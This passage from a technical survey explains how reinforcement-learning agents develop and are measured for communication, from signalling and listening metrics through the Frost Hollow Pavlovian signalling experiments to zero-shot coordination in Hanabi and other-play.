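In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it to earn more reward. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and any messages it has received, and gives probabilities for its acts and the messages it can send. The messages mean nothing at first. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a common learning rule, REINFORCE, makes a choice more probable if it led to reward and less probable otherwise. Urn learners work in much the same way, but they have a separate urn for each state, whereas in a neural network learning in one state can change behaviour in others.

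RIAL, a system from 2016, became the standard example. Its agents exchange discrete symbols, learn only from reward, and treat each other as part of the environment. In DIAL, by the same researchers, agents send continuous numbers, so training can trace errors back from the receiver's network into the sender's. This makes learning easier but, as Lazaridou and Baroni note, effectively turns the two agents into one large network.

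Agents that learn separately can get stuck in something like a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a slightly informative sender may not be enough to change this. If one act is clearly best without any messages, the receiver should still choose it when the sender provides only weak evidence for another. Training methods also often reward random behaviour to make agents explore, which makes messages more random.

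Researchers used to test for communication between agents mainly by checking whether a message channel increased their reward. This test is reasonable if the channel is the only way to succeed. In a game from *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), five agents try to pull five different levers, and each knows only its own ID number. Random choices cover 67 per cent of the levers on average, and agents without messages did about as well. Agents with messages did better, so they must have been using the messages.

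When agents also move around and affect one another, reward is harder to interpret. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that one algorithm may earn more reward than another because its agents act better, not because they communicate better. Lazaridou and Baroni add that a channel enlarges the network, which can help it learn even if the messages inform nobody. If reward drops when the channel is switched off after training, that doesn't prove the messages were useful, because neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input. Agents may also communicate without earning more reward, if a fixed habit would have coordinated them equally well.

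### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe and colleagues therefore separated two things that communication requires. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. If M, O and A are its sequences of messages, observations and acts over a whole episode, this means that

I(M; O) > 0 or I(M; A) > 0.

An agent shows *positive listening* if at least one message m from another agent changes its behaviour:

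‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

Here π is the agent's policy, o is its observation and 0 is a blank message. The double bars stand for the distance between the courses of behaviour the policy would produce in the two cases. Lowe and colleagues admit that these definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree. The practical question is therefore how much an agent signals or listens.

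Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a measure for each side. *Speaker consistency* concerns the link between an agent's message and its own next act. Jaques and colleagues scaled it to run from 0 to 1, but Lowe and colleagues use plain mutual information:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

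where the sum runs over acts and messages, and p(a, m) is how often the agent sends m and then does a. *Instantaneous coordination* uses the same formula, but a is now the *other* agent's next act. Speaker consistency is a measure of signalling, since it ignores the receiver entirely. Instantaneous coordination is a measure of listening, but it can miss a receiver that uses every message.

Lowe and colleagues give an example of this. Two agents, A and B, each choose act 1 or act 2. Chance sets new payoffs before every round, and both agents can see them. A always announces its act truthfully, and B chooses its best reply. B's best replies follow one of four patterns, which are equally common:

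| Payoffs in this round | B's act if A announces 1 | B's act if A announces 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 is always better for B | 1 | 1 |
| Act 2 is always better for B | 2 | 2 |
| B does better by matching A | 1 | 2 |
| B does better by differing from A | 2 | 1 |

Over many rounds, B does each act half the time, whichever message it receives. Instantaneous coordination is therefore zero, even though B's act depends entirely on the message in the last two kinds of round. The measure misses this because it pools rounds in which the same message requires different responses.

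### Changing the message

To avoid this problem, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*, which is similar to a measure Jaques and colleagues developed at the same time. It works by changing the message while keeping everything else the same, much like Calcott and colleagues' average control. The one-step version works as follows.

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation.
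2. Put each possible message m into the channel in turn, and record the probability p(a | m) of each act by the receiver.
3. Multiply by the probability p(m) that the sender would choose m in this game, to get p(a, m). Adding these up over the messages gives p(a).
4. Calculate the mutual information between message and act *within this game*, using the same formula as before.
5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

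If the experimenter in the example sets the two messages equally often, B's act carries 1 bit of information about the message when B wants to match or differ from A, and none when one act is always better. The average is half a bit, whereas instantaneous coordination was zero.

The choice of p(m) can greatly affect the measure. If A always picks the same act in a given game, it always announces the same act, so the other message has a probability of zero. Weighting messages by their probabilities would then make the measure zero, however closely B listened. Giving every message the same weight avoids this.

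### The matrix games

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents whose interests only partly overlapped. The agents played games like the one in the example. Each agent had two, four or eight possible acts, and two more messages than acts. In each round, both agents saw the payoffs, sent each other one message and then acted at the same time.

When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. They settled on one act each, or kept changing acts if their interests were directly opposed. When the payoffs changed every round, the messages started to predict the sender's own next act. Speaker consistency, which measures this, was between 0.19 and 0.54, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. (The scores seem to use natural logarithms, in which case a score of 1 is about 1.44 bits.) Judging by this measure, or just by which messages went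 with which acts, the agents seemed to be telling each other their plans.

Yet the messages had hardly any effect on the receivers. The minimum for the reported causal influence scores is the logarithm of the number of messages rather than zero. In the smallest games, the minimum was 1.386 and the average score was 1.408. The score was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of the games with two acts, 98 per cent of those with four and 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

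In a second, even clearer test, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so receivers could learn nothing from the messages. The original messages still predicted the senders' acts just as well. The table gives the speaker consistency for this and two other variations.

| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
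| Random messages reach the receiver | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages were linked to their acts because Lowe and colleagues built each agent to produce both from the same network, which split into separate outputs only at the end. To choose acts well, the shared part of the network has to group games that call for the same act. The message output takes its input from this shared part, so its messages tend to follow the same groups even if its own settings are random. This is why leaving the message output untrained made little difference. Giving messages their own network removed most of the link, although some remained in the games with four acts.

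The reason receivers didn't use these accidental clues is less obvious. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message, and found that the message barely improved the predictions. Both agents could see the payoffs, which already showed what the other was likely to do. Rewards were also nearly the same when random messages replaced the real ones, at 1.42 compared with 1.43 in the smallest games.

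The receivers therefore lost almost nothing by not listening. In Lewis's game, by contrast, the receiver can't see the state and depends on the signal. The matrix games are good evidence that speaker consistency can be high when nobody is communicating, but they don't show agents ignoring information they needed. Lowe and colleagues don't claim this failure is common, but they suspect it could occur wherever acts and messages share part of a network, which is a frequent design. They found the same pattern with another learning algorithm and agents that remembered the last five rounds.

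They found problems with other measures too. An agent that always sends the same message has the lowest possible message entropy, yet some researchers had taken low entropy as a sign of communication. Another test measures the strength of the connections that feed incoming messages into the receiver's network. If they are all zero, the agent cannot be listening. But in the matrix games these connections were about as strong as those for the payoffs, even though the messages hardly mattered.

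### Rewarding influence

Some researchers turned the measures into training goals. Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for messages that changed what others did. If e is the ordinary reward, the sender's total is αe + βc, where α and β are weights and

c = Σ D[p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)].

The sum runs over the other agents j. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities of agent j's acts, given the actual message m and j's situation sⱼ, and the average of those probabilities over the messages the sender could have sent instead.

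Jaques and colleagues argue that a sender is unlikely to earn this reward by misleading everyone, because receivers act only to earn ordinary reward and will learn to ignore messages that don't help them. They add that this may not hold when agents meet only once, since a liar then has no influence to lose.

They tested the idea with groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

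| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence through acts | 190 | 1,073 |

For most of training, agents that had a channel but no reward for influence also did worse than those with both. In Cleanup, the best results came from setting α to zero, so that the senders learned what to say from influence alone. But the last row of the table shows that agents could do slightly better without a message channel. In one Cleanup group, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could tell there was an apple outside its own view.

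Influence through messages was rare even after training, exceeding its average in less than 10 per cent of time steps. Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 training runs with different settings and found that agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages were useful, though some settings may have produced agents better at both responding to messages and collecting apples.

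### Rewarding signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues gave each side its own push towards using the channel. The sender's bonus is

λH(M) − (H(M | x) − H*)²,

where x is everything the sender has experienced so far in the episode, λ is a weight and H* is a target, usually about half the maximum entropy. The first term rewards the sender for using all its messages equally often overall. The second keeps its choice in any one situation from being too random. Maximising mutual information directly would seem simpler, but it led to poor results. The receiver's bonus is

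Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

where the sum runs over acts, x′ is the receiver's history with the messages removed, and π̄ is a prediction of its behaviour from that history alone. The receiver earns more the further its behaviour departs from what it would do without messages.

Neither bonus specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of earning one don't help with the task. The bonuses were meant only to get agents to start using the channel, so that ordinary reward could then shape the code. In the first test, sender and receiver each saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to give the sum. Without messages, the receiver could be right only one time in ten. In the second, *Treasure Hunt*, one agent could easily find treasure in a set of tunnels but never reach it, while the other could reach it but was slow to find it. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted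 the runs that did better than agents could without communicating.

| Training | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bonus | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling bonus | 98% | 84% |
| Both bonuses | 100% | 94% |

The digit game also showed that the bonuses worked by getting one agent to use the channel, which gave the other a reason to use it too. At intervals during training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given how the other was behaving. With a listening bonus, the sender's possible gain rose first, because its messages had some effect, while with a signalling bonus the receiver's rose first, because there was something to learn from the messages.

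Eccles and colleagues also tried a reward for influence like the one Jaques and colleagues used, but it didn't help in either game, and no run of the digit game succeeded with it. They suggest that the most influential message depends on how the receiver behaves rather than on what the sender sees. A sender could therefore earn the reward by sending the same message whatever its digit was.

To test whether the receiver in Treasure Hunt acted on messages, researchers took over the channel after 100 steps and kept sending the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. In a typical run, the receiver reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone. The code in this run was still crude. The sender went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether it held treasure, leaving its partner to search the others.

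### Messages that describe what the sender sees

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained senders to choose messages without using reward. Each sender learned to compress its view of the world into a short message from which a second network, its decoder, could reconstruct that view as closely as possible. This makes the messages informative from early in training, so only listening has to be learned from reward.

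They compared this method with ordinary training and with Eccles and colleagues' bonuses in three games. In the first, each agent had to name the kind of object in a picture that only its partner could see. In the second, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, and in the third, three agents had to find a goal in a grid.

| Training | Pictures (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps needed) |
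|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Signalling and listening bonuses | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Messages that reconstruct the view | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Lin and colleagues measured listening by how much more reward agents earned than agents without messages. This measure is convincing in the picture game, where an agent could learn what its partner saw only from a message. In the other two games, an agent could sometimes see the doors or the goal, so the increase is weaker evidence of listening.

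Letting the sender also learn from reward made results worse in two games and no better in the third. Lin and colleagues suspect that once messages depended on reward, the agents again had to search for a code together. A drawback of their method is that senders describe everything they see, whether or not it matters to anyone. The method also assumes that all agents have the same design and the same goal.

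### Newer tests of listening

Recent work still often uses reward to measure listening. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it by the reward gained from communication, and redefines speaker consistency as the similarity between messages about the same kind of event. An agent that sent the same message about everything would get a perfect score on this measure of consistency. The paper's example of listening is more persuasive. One agent finds prey and broadcasts a message, and a second agent, which cannot see, immediately turns and heads towards it.

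*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced every message with a zero after training. The success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent when the agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent when they could see only part of it. The paper concludes that the agents were actively using the messages. But the drops are very small, and the zeros themselves may have caused some of the loss, because a constant zero may be an unfamiliar input that disrupts the network, as Lowe and colleagues had warned.

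*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a much clearer result from a game where only the sender knew the target. Across 600,000 decisions, receivers were right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message, 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one and 50 per cent with none. Swapping the message while keeping the state fixed changed the probability of the receiver's act by 0.998 on average. The researchers had redesigned the game after an earlier version gave a negative result. As in the comparison between Lewis's game and the matrix games, whether agents heed messages seems to depend a good deal on whether they need the information.

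Lowe and colleagues' definition of listening compares a message with a blank, so a receiver that reacted the same way to every message would count as listening. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the effect of getting any message from the effect of getting a particular one. Besides removing the message, they replace it with one the same sender produced for a different problem. If the receiver does equally well with the replacement, the content of the original message wasn't helping. They worked with agents built on language models, but the method is general.

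A message can also change the receiver's behaviour for the worse. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, give the example of an agent that already knows the best act but gets a misleading message and does something else. Causal influence is high in this case, although the message did harm. They measure the value of a message by

ΔQ = Q(τ, a) − Q(τ, ã),

where Q estimates the team's future reward, τ is what the agents have seen and done so far, a is what they do with the message, and ã is what they would do if nobody received it. By training agents to stop sending messages of low value, Zuo and colleagues cut message traffic by 80 to 90 per cent while performance stayed close to that of leading methods. The measure needs care when two agents send the same useful news, because removing either message alone makes no difference and both then seem worthless.

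A message may improve the receiver's act without having the effect the sender had in mind. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied agents that took turns as sender and receiver but never saw each other's states or acts, only the signal and the shared reward. Suppose Ann says "ba" when it rains, and Ben correctly fetches an umbrella. Ben says "ba" when it is sunny, and Ann correctly fetches a hat. They always succeed, but Ann would fetch a hat if she heard the signal she herself sends for rain.

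Kondylidis and colleagues count a sender's intention as met only if the receiver does what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. By this standard, Ann and Ben misunderstand each other every time they use "ba", although they earn perfect rewards and each responds to what the other says. In the experiments, some pairs settled into such habits and had no reason to change them, since the habits never reduced their rewards.

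## Predictions turned into signals in the Frost Hollow experiments

Ann and Ben could misunderstand each other without noticing because "ba" had no fixed meaning for either of them at the start. Programmers can prevent this by fixing both halves of a code by hand, but then the code can't adapt. Pilarski and colleagues studied a compromise they call *Pavlovian signalling*. The sender learns to predict an event, and a fixed threshold turns its prediction into a one-bit signal. The receiver learns by trial and error what to do with the signal.

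Pavlovian signalling is named after Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell that came before food. The dogs learned when to expect food, but salivating was already a reflex. Here, the reflex is sending the signal. The sender learns when the event is coming but not what to signal about it, and it gets no reward when the receiver does well.

The signal is therefore *grounded* for the sender, meaning that its link to something in the world is fixed from the start. A 1 always means that a particular prediction has crossed a particular threshold. For the receiver, the bit has no meaning at first.

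### The Frost Hollow task

The test is a game set in a winter clearing, the Frost Hollow. A player gathers heat by standing in a sunbeam at the centre and earns a point of reward for each full load. Every so often a cold wind blows and takes all the heat from a player who isn't sheltering at the edge, but does no other harm. To keep the heat, the player has to set off for shelter before the wind starts.

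In the version for machines, the clearing is a row of seven positions, with the sunbeam in the middle and shelter at both ends, so reaching safety takes three steps. Each step in the sunbeam adds half a heat point. A reward takes 6 heat points in the harder setting and 4 in the easier one. In the *fixed* condition, eight calm steps alternate with two windy ones. In the *random* condition, the length of the calm varies from one wind to the next, and in the *drift* condition, it changes by small amounts that add up.

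The sender observes only whether the wind is blowing, but most versions of it have an internal clock. The receiver observes its own position, its heat, the wind and the signal. It has no memory of when the wind last blew.

### Predicting the wind

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect. A *general value function* does the same for any quantity the agent can observe. Three choices define the prediction: the quantity to add up, called the *cumulant* C; a discount γ, which gives later values less weight; and the policy that the prediction assumes. With a constant discount, the prediction in situation s at time t is

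v(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | s],

where E stands for the expected value. The sender learns it by comparing each prediction with what happens next. In its simplest form, the rule changes the current prediction V(now) by

α [C + γV(next) − V(now)],

where α is the learning rate. If the wind arrives sooner than the sender predicted, the expression in brackets is positive for the accumulation prediction below, and the prediction rises.

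Pilarski and colleagues tried two predictions about the wind. For the *accumulation* prediction, C is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The result rises as the wind gets closer. For the *countdown* prediction, C is 1 on every step, and γ is 1 until the wind starts and then 0. The total is the number of steps left, so it falls. In the fixed condition, perfect predictions would have these values:

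| Steps until the wind | Accumulation | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.91 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1 |

The sender signals when the accumulation prediction exceeds 2.05, or when the countdown is 3.0 or less. A perfect countdown therefore gives three steps' warning, exactly what a player in the sunbeam needs, and a perfect accumulation prediction gives four.

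The threshold discards most of the sender's information. Telling the ten steps of the cycle apart takes about 3.3 bits, but the signal can carry at most 1 bit at a time. In a preliminary test with longer signals, receivers tended to learn more slowly but did better in the end.

The quality of the predictions depends on the sender's clock. Pilarski and colleagues based their clocks on theories of how animal brains keep time. An *even clock* (their "bit cascade") restarts after each wind and moves to a new slot at every step. A *stretching clock* (a "tile-coded trace") also restarts, but its slots get longer as time passes, so it is less precise when the wind is due. A third clock runs on a fixed cycle regardless of the wind. It worked as well as the even clock in the fixed condition but was useless when the intervals varied. The simplest senders had no clock.

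### What the machine receivers learned

In the fixed condition, the predictions settled within about 500 steps, or 50 winds. Accumulation senders signalled consistently after about 200 steps. Countdown senders signalled constantly at first, because their predictions started at zero, below the threshold. They first signalled that no wind was near after about 100 steps. In the random and drift conditions the predictions never settled, because the senders kept adjusting to the latest intervals.

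*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the receivers needed roughly 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each to come close to their best performance, over a thousand times as long as the senders. The receivers had to learn how to gather heat as well as the value of the signal. Neither paper includes a pair that had to invent both halves of the code, so the experiments don't show how much time the fixed half saved.

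Without a signal, the receivers earned nothing in the harder setting. A player who stands in the sunbeam for all eight calm steps gathers only 4 heat points before the wind removes them. To reach the 6 points needed to earn anything, the player has to shelter in time to keep some heat through a wind.

With a signal, a receiver in the fixed condition can earn at most 50 points an episode, or one for every two winds. To do this, it shelters from every second wind. It gathers 3 heat points, shelters, gathers 3 more and gets its reward just before the next wind. It can then stay where it is during that wind, because it has no heat to lose. A receiver that ran for shelter at every warning would earn only about 33 points, because the walk there and back would leave only four steps of each cycle for the sunbeam, and each reward would take three cycles.

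The signal carries the same information before both winds, but the right response depends on the receiver's heat, which the sender can't observe. In Lewis's terms, the receiver does better to treat the signal as a report than as an order. With the best learning senders, receivers earned nearly as much as, or as much as, they did with an *oracle*, a program that knew exactly when the next wind would come.

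Even a sender without a clock could help. It has a single number for the whole cycle, which rises while the wind blows and falls during the calm. Its accumulation prediction therefore falls when it should rise. With a high learning rate, receivers did about as well with this sender as with most of the others. With a low learning rate, they scored about 30 points an episode in the fixed condition and almost nothing in the other two. The signals were backwards as forecasts, so they would have misled a receiver with the intended meaning built in. But if a signal reliably stops before the wind starts, a receiver can learn to leave when it stops.

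Pilarski and colleagues point out that the sender and receiver could also be two parts of one agent. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) combines learning from cues with learning from the results of actions in this way, in simulated agents that have to find routes around areas without GPS. Over 60 runs, these agents became competent far earlier than agents that learned only from the results of their actions.

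### When a perfect signal does harm

In the easier setting, a reward takes 4 heat points, exactly what a player gathers by standing in the sunbeam for a whole calm spell. In the fixed condition, learners without a signal discovered this and earned more than learners that got the oracle's perfect signal. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the signal wasn't useful here, so the receiver had to learn to ignore it, and that this is harder than learning without it.

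This is plausible because the receiver keeps a separate estimate for every combination of position, wind, heat and signal, so it has to learn the value of standing still twice, once with the signal on and once with it off. But the comparison covers the last 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, when a slow start should matter less. Some learners may instead have settled into sheltering, which still brings a reward, but only half as often. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a perfectly rational receiver could have ignored the signal and done no worse than without it, whereas these learners did worse when they had it.

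### A human receiver

For the virtual-reality version, the researchers replaced the learning receiver with a person wearing a headset, who walked around a space of three metres by two. A buzz in the left hand meant that the wind was blowing, and a buzz in the right hand was the sender's signal. Filling the heat gauge took almost 27 seconds and the calm spells lasted 12 to 22 seconds, so the participant had to shelter from the wind at least once for every point. Bird calls made it harder to count the seconds. The senders used the accumulation prediction with a threshold of 10 and started each trial untrained.

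Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, call this a pilot study. Pandemic restrictions kept them from recruiting outsiders, so one of the authors was the only participant and completed 90 five-minute trials, 30 with no sender, 30 with an even-clock sender and 30 with a stretching-clock sender. The participant didn't know the order of the trials and took no part in the analysis, but was an expert on how both senders learned.

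| | Even clock | Stretching clock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reliably useful in the fixed condition | after the sixth or seventh wind | after the second wind |
| When the participant usually left the sunbeam | often before the buzz | nearly always after it |

The stretching clock's long slots made its predictions less accurate but quicker to learn. Machine receivers had done at least as well with the even clock, but the participant relied more on the stretching one. The participant's notes after each session suggest that they came to trust a sender when it was right early in a trial. However, the stretching-clock sender also gave longer warnings, so the study can't show whether the participant valued the quicker learning or just the extra time.

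Neither sender led to a statistically significant increase in points. In the fixed condition, the wind caught the participant less often with either sender than with no sender. In the random condition, this was true only of the stretching-clock sender.

### Uses the designers had not planned

The designers meant the buzz as a cue to leave the sunbeam. In the fixed condition, the participant usually left before the even-clock sender buzzed, so their movements alone suggested that they were ignoring it. Yet the wind caught them less often than when they had no sender. The notes suggest that the buzz helped even when it came too late to act on, because the participant compared it with their own silent count of the seconds: "I mainly used it as a checksum." A buzz earlier or later than expected showed that either the count or the sender was off.

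A signal used in this way affects how the receiver times a later act. The one-step measure of causal influence covers only the receiver's next act, so it could miss this effect entirely. Any test of whether people move when the buzz comes could miss it too.

The participant also used the gap between buzz and wind to work out whether a trial was fixed, random or drifting, at least in the early sessions. The signal is only ever on or off, but its start time can vary continuously, and a receiver with a memory can learn from that timing. Counting was tiring (the notes for the second session begin "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh."), and with a sender they trusted, the participant could rest and let their mind wander until the buzz. Sometimes they realised in a slight panic that they had forgotten to count, but then the buzz came and they got away.

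When the participant felt the buzz and saw that the heat gauge was almost full, they would stay in the sunbeam, gambling that the gauge would fill before the wind came. This was the most striking use of the buzz, and nearly the opposite of the intended one. The participant called it "racing the pulse". They stored a point between a buzz and the following wind 14 times, 13 of them with the stretching-clock sender.

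Brenneis and colleagues suggest that this could be a sign of strong trust, but warn that this reading may be unfair because the even-clock sender rarely left enough time for a race. The count also includes only the times when the participant managed to store a point, so it doesn't show how often they raced and failed, or whether racing was worthwhile overall.

A racer reads the signal correctly but uses it in a way the designers did not intend. The buzz shows that a prediction has crossed a threshold, and the participant has learned roughly how many seconds usually remain after that. The best machine receivers do something similar when they stay in the sunbeam with no heat to lose. Pilarski and colleagues' maximal signalling system requires the receiver both to understand the sender's intent and to act on it, but a receiver with its own goals and knowledge can understand the intent and still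 have good reason not to do what the designers expected.

One expert participant's notes can show that such uses are possible, but not how common they are. Checking a private count against the buzz may well depend on knowing how the sender learns. The participant also wrote the notes after whole sessions, so most remarks aren't tied to a particular sender.

### When heeding a warning weakens it

In the Frost Hollow, the wind blows whatever the player does, so the sender keeps getting evidence however well the receiver responds. But many warnings are about events that the receiver can prevent. *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (Parker, Dawson and Pilarski, 2023) studied such a case, with a view to artificial limbs that could warn their users. A robot arm swung from side to side in a box, and the aim was to turn it back before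 it touched a wall. The sender learned to predict contact from the arm's position and speed, and signalled when the prediction passed a threshold.

Once the receiver acts on the warnings, the contacts stop. The sender then registers no contact near the wall, so its ordinary learning rule lowers the prediction. After enough safe swings, the prediction drops below the threshold, no warning comes, and the arm hits the wall. The sender relearns the danger, and the cycle repeats. In an earlier study, researchers avoided this by switching off learning before the test, which also removed the sender's ability to adapt.

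Parker and colleagues expected *off-policy* learning to solve the problem, because it can predict what would happen under a policy other than the current one, such as continuing towards the wall. In trials where a program moved the arm, the off-policy sender still forgot, and the arm touched the walls more often than with the better of two ordinary methods. The sender had a separate prediction for each direction and updated it only while the arm was moving that way, so it had fewer examples from which to learn each prediction.

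A simpler change worked better. The sender divided the arm's range into 32 bins and based its warning on the prediction for a bin ahead of the arm. An arm that turns back early enough never enters that bin, so its safe swings don't erase the prediction stored there. When the sender looked two bins ahead, the automated arm touched each wall only once.

Looking two bins ahead wasn't enough when a person controlled the arm. The only participant sat facing away from it, with white noise in their headphones, and relied on a warning sound. The arm kept moving during the delay before the sound started and while the participant reacted. Looking four bins ahead reduced the problem to one late contact in three trials of 50 back-and-forth movements. A warning in words would probably have to come even earlier. *Timing the Message* (2025), which studies how machines should notify people in urgent situations,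 observes that language can convey more than an instantaneous warning, but that senders then have to trade informativeness against timeliness.

A warning that never fades has a drawback too, because the walls may move. If they moved outwards, a receiver that always turned back at the warning would never enter the newly safe area, and the sender would keep warning about it. Parker and colleagues want the sender to be able to adapt when a person ignores the signal and finds that the wall is further away. A receiver who sometimes tests the warning would then give the sender information it couldn't get from one who always obeys.

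## Partners that were not trained together

The machine receivers in the Frost Hollow needed hundreds of episodes to learn the value of their sender's signal. A receiver that meets a new sender has no such history. If each has learned a perfect code with another partner, the two codes may well differ, and nothing in the signals shows this. For example, two lanterns in a steeple look the same whether they stand for land or for water. Researchers call working with such a partner straight away *zero-shot coordination*.

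### Self-play and cross-play

To measure the problem, researchers train agents in separate runs and then exchange partners. An agent's *self-play* score is what it earns with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. Its *cross-play* score is what it earns with an agent from another run. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two agents as

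XP(1, 2) = ½ [J(1, 2) + J(2, 1)],

where J(1, 2) is the average payoff when agent 1 takes the first role (here, the sender's) and agent 2 the second. Pairing an agent with itself in this formula gives its self-play score. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how far the agents depend on codes that only their training partners know.

In the lantern game with two states, agents that have learned either of the two opposite codes score 1 in self-play. If training is equally likely to produce either code, agents from separate runs match only half the time, so cross-play averages ½, the same as guessing. With n states, two codes picked at random from the n! possible ones agree on one state on average, so cross-play averages 1/n, which falls as n grows and is still no better than guessing.

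In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) devised a small game in which agents can avoid this risk by accepting a smaller payoff. The two players, Alice and Bob, share all payoffs. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the payoff, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which reduces the payoff by 5. She can also end the game for a sure payoff of 1. If she doesn't, Bob either guesses the pet, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or takes a sure 0.5.

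Agents that train together signal with the light and earn 10. When Hu and colleagues paired agents across ten runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the others lost 10. Removing the barrier earns 5 with any partner. If Bob always guesses, and p is the probability that he has the same code as Alice, using the light earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p). This is more than the 5 from removing the barrier only if p is more than ¾.

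### Hanabi

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The team tries to stack each colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card stacked, up to 25.

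On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding cards or completing stacks. The team loses a life for each wrong play. If it loses all three lives, the game ends with a score of 0, although some researchers count the cards already played instead.

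A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card, its owner learns that it is red and can also infer that it is ready to play, since the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

Experienced players also use a move called the *finesse*. Suppose Mia tells Olga that one of Olga's cards is a 2, and Olga will assume it is the white 2 that the team needs next. Noah, who plays between them, can see that it is really a red 2, which will fail unless somebody plays the red 1 first. Mia's hint makes sense only if Noah holds the red 1, so he plays the card he drew most recently. Mia gets two cards played with one hint, without mentioning Noah's hand.

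Such moves require players to expect the same reasoning from each other. When Bard and colleagues formed teams of agents trained in separate runs, the teams scored barely above zero.

### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method with the example of a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so agents from separate training runs average about 0.11 when paired. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

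Other-play leads agents to such choices by relabelling the partner. The method needs a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming its states, observations and acts that leave the game itself unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for policies π¹ and π² that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from Φ, φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling, and E is the average over the draws. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. In every training game, each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own way. If one agent points out red cards to mean "discard your first card", its partner sees a hint about some other colour, so the agents can't make this code work.

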